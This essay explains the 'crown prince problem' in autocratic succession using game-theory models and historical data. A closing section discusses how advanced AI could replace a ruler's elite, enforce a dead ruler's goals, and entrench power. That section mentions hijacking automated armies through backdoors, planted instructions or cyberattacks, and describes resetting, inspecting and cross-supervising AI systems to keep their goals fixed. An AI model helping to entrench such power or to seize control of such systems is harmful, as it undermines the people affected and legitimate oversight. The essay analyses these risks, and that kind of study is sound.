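# The crown prince problem: autocratic succession and control over powerful AI

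## Why is a named heir dangerous to an autocrat?

The crown prince problem is the danger that a ruler's publicly designated successor will remove him rather than wait for him to die or leave. The successor has a motive, because he would gain the throne, and he acquires the means as officials and soldiers begin to court the man they expect to serve next. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in a 1952 article on succession in dictatorships, and the economist Gordon Tullock took it up in his book *Autocracy* (1987). Naming nobody is also risky, because a ruler depends on an elite of officials, officers and allies who want to know who will protect their positions once he is gone. The same tension may arise over control of powerful AI systems, which a ruler could pass on or lose to a subordinate.

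Elizabeth I of England had no children and refused to name a successor during her reign of more than forty years. She told the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked their present government and had "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed," as the political scientist Jørgen Møller quotes in a 2022 essay on OUPblog. Elizabeth had herself been next in line under her half-sister Mary I, who jailed her on suspicion of fomenting a revolt, according to Fordham University's history sourcebook.

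Elizabeth's leading subjects had their own reasons to press her about the succession. Historic Royal Palaces connects some of their appeals with fears for her health, such as when she caught smallpox in 1562. In November 1566 sixty members of the Lords and Commons urged her to marry and settle the succession. In her furious reply, which survives in The National Archives' *Speech to a joint delegation*, she called their manoeuvre very nearly a traitorous trick. Five years earlier her secretary, William Cecil, had privately described a possible bargain to a colleague in a letter that Folgerpedia reproduces. Mary, Queen of Scots would surrender her claim to Elizabeth's throne, and England would recognise her as next in line if Elizabeth died childless. Cecil himself hoped Elizabeth would marry and have a son. She did neither, and in 1603 the crown passed smoothly to Mary's son James. Elizabeth's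 silence had done her little harm, but one lucky outcome is weak evidence that silence is safe.

### The elite's fear and the heir's temptation

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014), a study of European monarchies, separates the danger of naming no heir from the danger of naming one. If the ruler names nobody, the elite still has good reason to keep him while he lives, because he shares his income with them, a coup may fail, and whoever wins a power struggle tends to dispose of his competitors. But without a known successor, his supporters cannot agree on who should rule after he dies, which is called the coordination problem. Loyalty to an ageing ruler earns no reward after his death, so his supporters prepare for the struggle in advance, a point that Kokkonen and Sundell take from Herz. Rush (1962), in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, wrote of Soviet politics that the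 day of the succession crisis "casts a long shadow before." Some supporters may strike first, since the leader of a successful coup becomes the obvious person for everyone else to rally around.

Naming an heir settles who comes next, but it also creates a rival. Marovic (2022) describes the heir as a second centre of power, to whom a faction that loses an argument with the ruler can turn in the hope that he will one day reverse the decision. This can happen even if the heir plots nothing. If he does plot, he is unusually well placed, because he expects to take power himself, while an ordinary assassin has to fear whoever takes power next. Tullock, in a passage that Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) reproduce in *Successor's Dillemma*, wrote that formal designation gives the successor strong motives for assassination and "reasonable security that he will get away with it."

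Some rulers try to choose an heir without giving him enough power to threaten them. In Rush's account, Stalin treated Georgy Malenkov as his heir but gave Nikita Khrushchev control of key parts of the party organization so that Malenkov could not challenge Stalin. Khrushchev won the succession struggle after Stalin's death. Li and colleagues, however, list Stalin among the dictators who appointed no successor, so even whether a ruler named an heir can be disputed.

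### Tullock's remedy

Many autocrats avoid naming an heir. Short summaries of Herz and Tullock sometimes say that autocrats never name one, but both men's arguments were more qualified. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, Herz saw danger in leaving the position empty as well as in filling it. Tullock supposed that a dictator would normally like his country to run well after his death, but would care more about staying alive. He also accepted that some dictators do name a successor. A reader's notes on Tullock's book *Autocracy*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, record his observation that these successors are mostly too weak to build a rival coalition; South Korea's Syngman Rhee, for instance, had a vice president older than himself.

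Tullock's remedy was a much younger heir, ideally a son. A ruler of 55 might have a son of 25 and a brother of 52. The son can expect to reign for decades after his father's natural death, so he has little to gain from a coup that might kill him. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Tullock as writing that "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die." The brother, however, may never reign if he waits. A young heir also suits the elite because he has a long reign ahead in which to keep rewarding them. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, treats Tullock's hypothesis as a claim that hereditary succession appeals both to the ruler and to members of the elite outside his family who dread a leadership struggle.

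The rule of succession matters because it affects whether the heir is known and how long he can expect to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell describe three rules that were common in medieval Europe. Under election, the elite chose a king, usually from within the royal family. The king had no crown prince to fear, but nobody could be sure who would follow him. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the ruler's next eldest brother before any son. The elite knew who the successor was, and he was old enough to lead an army, but he was often too close to the king in age to wait patiently. Under primogeniture, the throne went to the eldest child, historically the eldest son, so the heir was known and a generation younger than the king. Kokkonen and Sundell found that European monarchs under primogeniture lost their thrones less often.

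Primogeniture had drawbacks. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who put the probability that a king's son is the most talented person for the job near zero, though he thought uncertainty about the succession was worse. Primogeniture also put children on the throne. Henry III of England was nine when he succeeded in 1216, and his regents had to fight a civil war on his behalf. Some sons also did not wait to inherit. Li and colleagues cite Li Yuan, the first Tang emperor, who lost his throne to his son Li Shimin in the seventh century.

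### Zhou's model, step by step

Tullock compares heirs at a single moment, but a real heir may hold the position for twenty years, growing stronger as the ruler weakens. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, models that long relationship as a game between a ruler, called "she," and one candidate for the succession, called "he." The candidate's power relative to hers starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and each period of the game has four stages.

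1. **Designation.** If the position is empty, the ruler decides whether to fill it. Chance then determines whether she dies in this period, with a probability that climbs towards certainty as she ages. If she dies without an heir, the regime falls into chaos. If she has one, his probability of taking the throne is his power plus a bonus for institutional protection, such as a custom of primogeniture, up to a maximum of 1.
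2. **Gathering power.** If she lives, the heir chooses between a strong effort to build power, which may or may not pay off, and a weak one. His power rises a little either way, because members of the elite gather around a designated successor whether or not he courts them.
3. **Challenge.** Both players see how strong he has become, and he decides whether to move against her. His probability of winning equals his power.
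4. **Removal.** If he has stayed loyal, she decides whether to strip him of his title.

Because the heir moves before the ruler, he can strike at the third stage if he expects her to remove him at the fourth.

An heir who reaches the throne receives its full value. One who fails in a challenge, loses his title, or cannot hold on to power after the ruler's death suffers a fixed loss. Chinese history supports treating dismissal as severely as a failed coup. Zhou counts 27 crown princes since 221 BC who lost their titles, and 21 of them died by order of the emperor who removed them or of the next one. The ruler receives an income for as long as she reigns and suffers a loss if the heir overthrows her. She receives a further benefit, representing her legacy, only if she dies naturally and the heir succeeds her.

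When the ruler starts out healthy and the heir starts out weak, their relationship passes through three phases. In the first, the honeymoon, the heir poses no threat, so the ruler leaves him alone and he builds power as fast as he can. In the second, mutual suspicion, she tolerates his power only up to a limit, which rises over time but more and more slowly. An heir of middling strength does best to keep a low profile, since he cannot yet win a fight. But his power still creeps upwards, and if she stays healthy for long enough, it will approach her limit. He then does best to arm himself as quickly as possible for a conflict he expects anyway. In the final phase, transition, her death is close. Removing him would leave the regime with no successor, so she no longer wants to, and the probability of conflict falls towards zero. If the ruler's health fails quickly, the relationship may skip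 the middle phase.

In Zhou's model, both players see the heir's strength accurately, and other candidates never conspire to turn the ruler against him. In a real court, rumour and intrigue would presumably make the middle phase more dangerous.

### Why delay can be wise and never naming is not

A healthy ruler who names a powerful candidate risks an immediate fight. Zhou shows that her best time to name an heir falls between an earliest and a latest date. Both dates move later if the candidate starts with more power or can gain it faster, and the earliest date also moves later if she would lose more by being overthrown. If the candidate is already strong enough to be sure of winning, she should wait until she is close to death. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela named Nicolás Maduro only shortly before dying in 2013, and Li and colleagues note that naming an heir so late leaves the successor little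 time to build his own base.

A ruler with no heir can look forward only to her remaining years of income, whose value shrinks to nothing as death approaches. The prospect of a legacy does not shrink in this way, so naming an heir must eventually become the better choice.

This result depends on the ruler caring about what happens after she dies. If she didn't, an heir in Zhou's model would bring her only risk, because the model leaves out any help he might give her while she is alive. The model therefore probably understates the case for naming an heir. The coordination problem can threaten a ruler well before her deathbed. *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* (Konrad and Mui, 2017) also identifies a barrier effect, in which an heir protects the ruler because rivals must defeat them both.

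### Fear without greed

Zhou finds that an autocrat and her heir can fight even when the heir would have been content to wait. The autocrat may remove him because he could become a threat, and he may attack because he expects her to remove him. Tullock had earlier made a similar argument, in a passage that Econlib (2009) reproduces. He reasons that a dictator knows his immediate subordinates as well as anyone does, so a subordinate who looks able to overthrow him is probably about to lose his post.

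This simplified example uses Zhou's payoffs but not the full model. The heir's power is 0.3, and institutional protection adds 0.3 if the ruler dies. Taking the throne has a payoff of 10 for the heir, failure has a payoff of −5, and the ruler has a 0.1 chance of dying each year. The heir's power stays fixed, and there is no discounting, so he values a later reward as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the throne is worth 10 to the heir and ruin is worth −5. If he challenges the ruler now, he has a 30% chance of winning, so rebelling is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. If he is certain to keep his title, he can wait for her to die and then take the throne with probability 0.6. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so he waits. Now suppose he learns that she will remove him next year if she is still alive, and there is a 10% chance that she dies before then. Waiting is now worth 0.1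 × 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.1, which is worse than rebelling. He therefore rebels, even though he is no stronger or greedier than before and will probably lose.

In this example, rebelling is the heir's better choice if he has more than a one-half chance of losing his title before the ruler dies.

An impatient heir may rebel out of greed. A secure heir who does not discount future rewards never gains by rebelling, because his chances after the ruler's death are at least as good as his chances now. But if his power is 0.7 and he values a reward one year away at only 90 per cent of the same reward today, a challenge is worth 5.5 and secure waiting about 4.7, so he strikes even though nobody threatens him. In these terms, Tullock's young son is an heir who loses little by waiting.

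Institutional protection works mainly by reducing the heir's fear. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the original example, the heir will tolerate a risk of removal of up to 62.5 per cent before he rebels. Zhou finds a similar pattern in imperial China, where custom favoured the son of an empress. Emperors took an average of 1.56 years to appoint such a son and 3.56 years to appoint anyone else. Empresses' sons came into conflict with the emperor in 4 of 46 cases (8.7 per cent), compared with 20.1 per cent for other heirs. Conflict was also more common when the emperor had more possible replacements. It occurred with 13.1 per cent of crown princes who had five brothers or fewer and 30 per cent of those who had more than ten. These figures fit the model, but they are raw comparisons, and the 8.7 per cent rate is based on only four conflicts.

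Protection can also backfire. It may encourage a ruler to name her heir earlier, which gives him more years to grow strong, and a fixed order of succession takes the choice of timing away from her. If the rule gives a healthy ruler an heir who is already powerful, Zhou's model predicts no honeymoon. This happens routinely under agnatic seniority, because a king's brother has had almost as long as the king to gather allies. Tullock would also expect trouble from the brother, but because the brother is running out of time. Both explanations fit Saudi Arabia, where the crown had long passed among its founder's sons. King Salman came to the throne in 2015 with a crown prince, Muqrin, whom his predecessor had placed in the line of succession. Salman removed Muqrin almost at once, dismissed the next crown prince within about two years, and gave the title to his own son Mohammed, who was 31.

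## Do named successors actually endanger rulers?

European monarchies offer the largest test of whether a son makes a safer heir than a brother. Medieval and early modern kingdoms often wrote down their plans for the succession, which modern dictators seldom do, and their rules differed. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They excluded defeats by foreign powers because the crown prince problem concerns threats from inside the regime.

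| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to the actual successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The order stays the same under a narrower definition that leaves out almost all murders and deaths in civil wars. The shares then fall to 8 per cent under primogeniture, 21 per cent under election and 43 per cent under agnatic seniority.

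### Was primogeniture the cause?

Murders of European rulers became much rarer between the eleventh and eighteenth centuries, while primogeniture was spreading, so the raw shares might only reflect calmer politics. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore allowed for trends over time when they estimated a monarch's risk of losing the throne at any given point in the reign. They found that this risk was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, and 98 per cent higher under agnatic seniority than under election.

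Primogeniture kept most of its advantage after the addition of controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The hazard of deposition was 63 per cent lower than under election. The extra risk under agnatic seniority shrank to 38 per cent, which could easily be chance, although it remained large under the narrower definition of deposition.

Even with these controls, cause and effect might run the other way, since perhaps kings could impose primogeniture only where they had already subdued their nobles. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period, so Kokkonen and Sundell could compare each country with itself. The hazard was 66 per cent lower in a country's years of primogeniture than in its years of election, and about 2.6 times as high in its years of agnatic seniority. Monarchs with a parliament faced about half the risk of those without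 one when the comparison included differences between countries, but this gap disappeared within countries.

The within-country test removes the influence of anything that stays constant about a country, such as its geography. It does not rule out the possibility that kings adopted primogeniture when they were unusually strong. The coding may also slightly overstate stability, because it counted a succession law only if a successor had taken the throne under it and survived his first year. But that requirement applied to every type of law, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 16 and 49 per cent.

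Although primogeniture made monarchs safer at home, it at first raised the risk that foreign enemies would depose them, perhaps because it produced inexperienced war leaders. It became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

### Sons and brothers

Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to lose their thrones as monarchs whose sons succeeded them, and six times as likely under the narrower definition. When Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for the successor's relationship to the monarch, the apparent benefit of primogeniture shrank, as Tullock's argument predicts if the rule protected kings partly by giving them sons as heirs.

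But the comparison uses the person who actually came next, who is known only after the reign ends. If a man overthrows his brother and succeeds him, the data will show a deposed king followed by a brother, whether or not that brother had been named heir. A king who dies peacefully in old age has also had more time to raise a son. Both patterns would make brothers look more dangerous than they were. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that the measure may be biased in this way and do not treat the result as definitive. They would have preferred to compare the ages of all potential heirs, but for many states the birth dates do not survive.

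They also looked at 44 monarchs who came to power in nine absolute monarchies after 1900. None was deposed in Bahrain, Brunei or Morocco, which practised primogeniture, while each of the other six countries had at least one deposition. Three countries are too few to show that primogeniture made the difference, but the pattern matches the European one.

### Heirs in modern autocracies

Most modern autocracies have no formal successor. Sharman's working paper *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (2023) found a vice president in 20 per cent of 2,283 country-years (one country observed for one year). Lee's undergraduate thesis *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (2026) used a broader definition and put the figure at about 21 per cent for 1966 to 2023. Hereditary succession was in place about 3 per cent of the time.

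The share of autocracies with a named successor depends heavily on what counts as a successor. *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (Sharman, 2024) examined the constitutions of autocracies in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2016. About 10 per cent of the observations had no rule for replacing a dead ruler, 69 per cent provided for a caretaker to hold office briefly while others chose a permanent leader, and 15 per cent named someone to serve out the full term.

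A constitutional succession rule may also have little effect. Cameroon's 1996 constitution made the president of the Senate next in line, but President Paul Biya did not call Senate elections until 2013, so that office did not exist for 17 years. In Chad and Togo, sons took over after their fathers died, although each country's constitution put someone else next in line.

Regimes without an heir often survive the ruler's death. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, concludes that a ruler's death in office seldom leads to regime change, and Sharman's 2024 paper cites an estimate that an autocracy has a 25 per cent chance of collapsing after its ruler dies. Elites with much to lose can apparently agree on a replacement at short notice. That weakens one part of the coordination problem, but it is little help in estimating how many rulers fell earlier because their supporters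 feared what would follow.

Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* covers 258 non-monarchical autocrats who ruled after the Second World War. In 22 cases, a ruler could plausibly have handed power to a son. The outcome depended heavily on whether the ruler or the ruling party came first. In seven cases the ruler came first, and the elite had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. Five of these rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party came first, only three of fifteen rulers installed a son.

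These results support Tullock's claim that an elite will accept a ruler's son to avoid a power struggle. They are weaker evidence that sons make rulers safe, because Brownlee excluded cases in which the regime fell for other reasons before the succession. For example, Saddam Hussein had a son as heir apparent when a foreign invasion removed him.

Brownlee also lists relatives other than sons who proved dangerous. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic faced a plot by one of his brothers in the 1930s, and Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle Francisco Macías Nguema in 1979. Being 18 years younger than his uncle was not enough to make Obiang wait.

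Frantz and Stein (2017) conclude in *Countering Coups* that succession rules protect modern dictators from coup attempts. An official with a good chance of promotion gains more by waiting than by plotting, and his waiting makes it harder for others to assemble a conspiracy. Lee, summarising their argument, adds that a plotter can betray the conspiracy and hope to move up the line of succession as a reward.

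Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions if their constitutions named the vice president as successor. Meng argues that a vice president controls resources and can deter other factions from challenging the handover, whereas a successor with no power base cannot. But a vice president could also use those resources to take power from the ruler early.

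North Korea's rulers may have found a partial way around the crown prince problem. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, Goldring and Ward (2025) argue that rulers with highly personal power build a base for the heir from people outside their own inner circle. Once in office, the heir relies on these people while he sidelines his predecessor's associates, and later he turns on some of his own supporters too. This could give the heir allies without making allies of the men closest to the ruler, though Goldring and Ward focus mainly on how it helps him govern afterwards. Secrecy can also help. According to Lee, Kim Jong Il did not reveal his son's name to the public until the year before he died.

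### The barrier effect

The main theoretical reply to Herz is the barrier effect, in which an heir who expects to inherit has a reason to defend the ruler against everyone else. Konrad and Mui make this argument in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, which models a contest between a king, a prince he may appoint as successor, and a duke who wants the throne. Appointing the prince makes him a more dangerous opponent than the duke, which they call the elevated threat effect. The king benefits if the prince's help against the duke outweighs this added threat.

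An example much cruder than their model shows how the barrier works. Suppose the throne is worth 10 to the duke, a failed coup is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he has a 40 per cent chance of defeating the king, a coup is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so he attacks. Now suppose the king appoints a prince. The duke must defeat the prince too, and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. His chance of reaching the throne falls to 20 per cent, and a coup is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so he does not attack.

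But the king is safer only if the prince also prefers to wait. As in Zhou's model, that depends on how strong the prince is and whether he expects to keep his title.

Lee objects that Konrad and Mui never allow the prince and the duke to conspire together. In Lee's model, a successor may use his new position against the ruler, and appointing one helps the ruler survive only in a narrow range of circumstances. Lee and Sharman also point to a danger that Herz's argument leaves out. Once a ruler names a successor, everyone else with ambitions knows they have lost, and they may strike before the successor consolidates his power.

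Robert Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe involved both this danger and an heir's fear of losing his place. Mugabe created the vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, and later used it to set possible successors against each other. From 2004 the main rivals were Joice Mujuru, then vice president, and Emmerson Mnangagwa. In 2014 Mugabe replaced Mujuru with Mnangagwa and began to promote his wife, Grace, as the alternative. He dismissed Mnangagwa in 2017 to clear the way for her. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who overthrew Mugabe soon afterwards.

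Mexico's presidents handled their disappointed rivals better. Under the *dedazo*, or "tap of the finger", each president chose his successor from the cabinet near the end of his six-year term. Until then he made it appear that three or four ministers were in contention. The ruling party then rallied around his choice before the losers could act. Sharman counts eleven peaceful transfers of power under this system between 1934 and 2000. The fixed term must have helped, because the chosen man had only a short wait and knew exactly when it would end.

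### Do safe rulers name successors?

If rulers appoint successors mainly when they already feel safe, regimes with successors will suffer fewer coups even if having a successor does nothing to prevent them. Sharman's 2023 paper tests this possibility. Meng had expected the opposite, that succession rules would appear where rulers were most likely to lose power violently, because a secure ruler would not need them.

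Sharman estimated the risk of a successful coup in 2,400 country-years across 103 autocracies between 1961 and 2006. The estimates came from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here, 1,000), and used 23 variables, including the ruler's age, national income and the presence of a ruling party. When a given country's estimated risk rose by 10 percentage points, its probability of having a vice president fell by between 3.8 and 5.5 points.

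El Salvador illustrates the pattern and also a problem with it. The estimated risk rose from about 20 per cent in 1979 to 45 per cent in 1980, then dropped to 11 per cent in 1981. The country had a vice president in 1975, had none for most of 1980, and regained one that December. But it lacked one because the junta that seized power in October 1979 had suspended the office, not because a ruler had decided that an heir was too dangerous.

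The direction of causation is uncertain in general. Sharman's theory predicts a link between vice presidents and low coup risk, but the link could also arise if vice presidents help prevent coups, as Frantz and Stein's argument implies. Coup risk also explains only about 1 per cent of the variation within countries in whether there was a vice president. The paper is evidence against the idea that threatened rulers turn to successors for protection. It also gives good reason to doubt that all the apparent benefit of succession rules is real, though it does not show that the benefit is zero.

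Li and colleagues find that dictators appoint successors only when they can remove them. This is close to Sharman's conclusion but comes from a different sample, 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011. Li and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Kennedy, who argues that dictators with designated successors tend to have shorter tenures and to choose older successors. That fits Tullock's warning about heirs who have reason not to wait, but insecure rulers might also be more likely to settle for an older deputy.

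This evidence also does not test Herz's original claim directly. Kokkonen and Sundell count depositions by any domestic enemy, Frantz and Stein study coup attempts in general, and Meng studies whether transitions are peaceful. These outcomes combine the danger from the heir with any protection he gives against other people. An heir could be the ruler's most dangerous rival and still leave him safer overall by deterring several lesser ones.

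### Uganda's unnamed heir

Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has ruled since 1986, and the contest to succeed him illustrates the coordination problem. Before the 2026 election, the Georgetown Security Studies Review reported that he had not announced a successor. His son Muhoozi Kainerugaba, the head of the armed forces, was publicly trading insults with his brother-in-law Odrek Rwabwogo, a senior presidential adviser. Both men reportedly wanted to succeed Museveni. In January 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed Uganda with Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire among the countries heading for "actuarially inescapable transitions".

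Museveni has not named a successor, but his son Muhoozi, a potential heir, has a power base because he commands the army. Even though he is the ruler's son, Muhoozi complained openly about waiting and launched a presidential campaign, which he later abandoned. A ruler in this position runs some of the risks of having a crown prince, while his supporters still do not know whom to follow.

Whether a ruler has named an heir is therefore a poor guide to how much danger he is in. Primogeniture and agnatic seniority both identify the next ruler in advance, but European kings under primogeniture were much safer than elected monarchs, while those under agnatic seniority were no safer. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler does better with no clear successor than with one of about his own age. The heir's age is the best-supported explanation for the difference, despite the flaws in the comparison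 of sons and brothers. There is less evidence about the heir's power base and his security in the position, and more of it comes from individual cases. For example, Mnangagwa served as Mugabe's vice president for three years and overthrew him only after losing the job.

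## Could AI spare a ruler from needing an heir, and who would inherit the AI?

An autocrat needs an heir mainly to reassure his supporters and to secure his legacy. Advanced AI could weaken both reasons by replacing the supporters, carrying out the ruler's wishes after he dies, or helping doctors keep him alive so long that people stop planning for his death.

Most writers on these possibilities worry about lock-in, in which a set of values or a holder of power becomes extremely hard to displace for a very long time. They often mention a "succession problem", by which they mean that a new leader may run the country differently or that the regime may fall apart. Herz and Tullock worried instead about an heir who would seize power rather than wait to inherit it. Claims about how AI would affect that danger are mostly inference.

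### Replacing the elite

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator with sufficiently capable AI could instead build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots. He could also keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and regularly replace his whole AI workforce with fresh copies of it, which no ruler has been able to do with human officers.

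Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They distinguish coups that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow from rebellions that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. Automating the critical jobs would rule out such coups, and a regime with a large enough advantage in force could defeat everyone else.

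If that happened, the coordination problem would disappear, because it arises only when a ruler needs people who might desert him. He would also have less need for an heir to protect him from rivals.

But no regime could replace all its officers on the same day. While machines do half the army's work, the human half can still mount a coup, and the engineers who maintain the machines become a new elite whose loyalty matters a great deal. Officers who expect to be useless in five years also have a reason to act now. They resemble Zhou's crown prince, who rebels despite poor odds once he learns he is about to lose his title. A ruler who starts replacing his generals before he can do without them might need to reassure them about the future more than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone else could take control of an automated army through hidden backdoors, instructions planted by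 insiders, or a cyberattack.

Even a complete transition protects the ruler only while he is alive. He will still die, and the machines will still exist.

### Obeying a dead ruler

Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution run by AGI could go on pursuing someone's goals long after his death, if it stored those goals in enough detail. Written instructions are a poor way to do this because their writers can't be consulted after they die. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of a new technology. A regime could instead store a mind, either an emulation of the ruler's brain or an AI that had learned from him over a long time how to handle difficult cases. Error-correcting software would keep the copies identical, and storing them in many places would protect them from any local disaster.

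When an unfamiliar case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a decision. A fresh copy's values have had no time to drift. But its answer might depend on how someone summarised the facts, so the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. If a line of argument kept producing disagreement, a cautious institution could refuse to consider it. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing progress in philosophy.

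Other AI systems would do the daily work, and learning about the world as they did it might gradually change their goals. The institution could reset them often to a state it had already tested. It could also put them through simulated crises, inspect their internal computations, and have less experienced copies approve their decisions. Each supervisor would only need to check whether a system was trying to do what the central interpreters wanted, which is simpler than understanding everything the dead ruler valued.

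In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the same method to a constitution that AGI enforces. He compares reloading the original AI to letting the Supreme Court "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" whenever it had a question.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They think storing goals is close to solved in principle, but are less sure that anyone can give AI the right goals and keep them from drifting. Their boldest claim, that an institution could last for millions of years, assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. An autocrat in one country would have much less power than such a coalition.

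An AI executor would appeal to such an autocrat mainly because it could secure his legacy without creating a rival. In Zhou's model, the prospect of a legacy eventually persuades an ageing ruler to name an heir, but an heir gives courtiers a new man to gather around. The ruler might even order the AI to keep his supporters in their jobs after his death. That would address their main worry, but only if they believed that he had given the order and would not change it.

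Somebody has to interpret a dead ruler's instructions. If human officials decide which questions reach the stored mind and what information it gets about them, they have roughly the power of regents for a child king. If AI systems decide, the ruler has in effect appointed them as successors. The arrangement is also first tested after the ruler has died and can no longer defend it. Officials with access to the data centres might switch the AI off, unless machines were already guarding the buildings. An AI executor is therefore of little use to a ruler who still depends on a human elite.

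### How likely is permanent rule?

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which appears to date from 2024, is by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on. It gives a numerical estimate for the most extreme outcome, stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. Totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to foreign enemies, resistance at home or a failed succession, and AI might help a dictator guard against each of these.

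80,000 Hours gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent, and it judges the overall risk to be below 1 per cent, though it says it is very unsure of all the inputs. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left.

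Neither estimate measures how likely AI is to free a ruler from needing an heir. 80,000 Hours' final step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, and its 5 per cent figure largely reflects the resistance it expects from the rest of the world. A dictator who only wanted to die in office without naming an heir would have to control his own country for a few decades. That is much easier, and some rulers have done it without AI.

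### Keeping the ruler alive

Rulers have long tried to delay succession by prolonging their lives. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. 80,000 Hours, drawing on a book by MacAskill, also lists North Korea's Kim Il Sung, who received blood transfusions from young people, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev, whose state-funded research reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. If AI greatly accelerated medical research, it might extend rulers' lives more effectively.

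It is unclear how much a longer life would help a ruler stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggested that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons before old age can remove them. Life extension would help a ruler far more if he had already automated his army, because old age would then be one of the few things left that could remove him.

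A ruler might not need to solve both problems at once. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. A ruler could postpone the question of an heir in the same way, as long as he never misjudged how much time he had left.

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. If the copies inherited Stalin's ambition, any of them might try to seize power. Finnveden and colleagues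 suggest altering the copies to make them more single-minded, or using newly designed AI instead.

Longer life removes the need for an heir only if death becomes remote. If doctors give a 70-year-old ruler another 20 years, his supporters still have to think about what follows. For a ruler who has already named an heir, those 20 years could be dangerous. In Zhou's model, the period of mutual suspicion ends because the ruler's death is approaching, so it lasts longer if the ruler stays healthy. Zhou's ruler has an ordinary lifespan, so applying the model to AI-driven medicine is an inference.

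The simplified example earlier shows how large the effect could be. The heir in that example rebels if he has more than a one-half chance of losing his title before the ruler dies. Suppose she has a 2 per cent chance of dismissing him in any year she survives. If she has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, he has about a 15 per cent chance of losing the title first, so he waits. If medicine cuts her annual chance of dying to 1 per cent, his chance of losing the title first rises to about 66 per cent, and he rebels. She is no more likely to dismiss him in any year she survives, but she can expect to survive many more years.

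An heir who feels secure can also run out of patience. Suppose he is certain to keep his title, but values a reward one year away at 90 per cent of the same reward today. If the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, he attacks only when his chance of winning is above about 60 per cent. If she has a 1 per cent chance, he attacks when it is above about 36 per cent. Giving him the same medical treatment might calm him. If a longer life made him discount the future by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold would rise to about 63 per cent. But the treatment would not reassure an heir who feared dismissal.

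Tullock's remedy of a much younger heir would also be less effective if neither father nor son aged, because the son could no longer count on outliving his father by decades.

### Would a secure ruler behave better?

Some writers on AI think a ruler with completely secure power might become a better person. Many past rulers were cruel out of fear, since a king who lost his throne often lost his life and his family too. Others were cruel because they wanted land or labour. A ruler with loyal AI would have nobody to fear and more wealth than he could use, so he would give up almost nothing by treating people well. An honest AI adviser could also tell him things courtiers hide, and he would have decades to reflect.

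The argument about fear fits the history of crown princes. Chinese emperors had most of their dismissed crown princes killed, and an emperor nobody could overthrow would have had less reason to do so.

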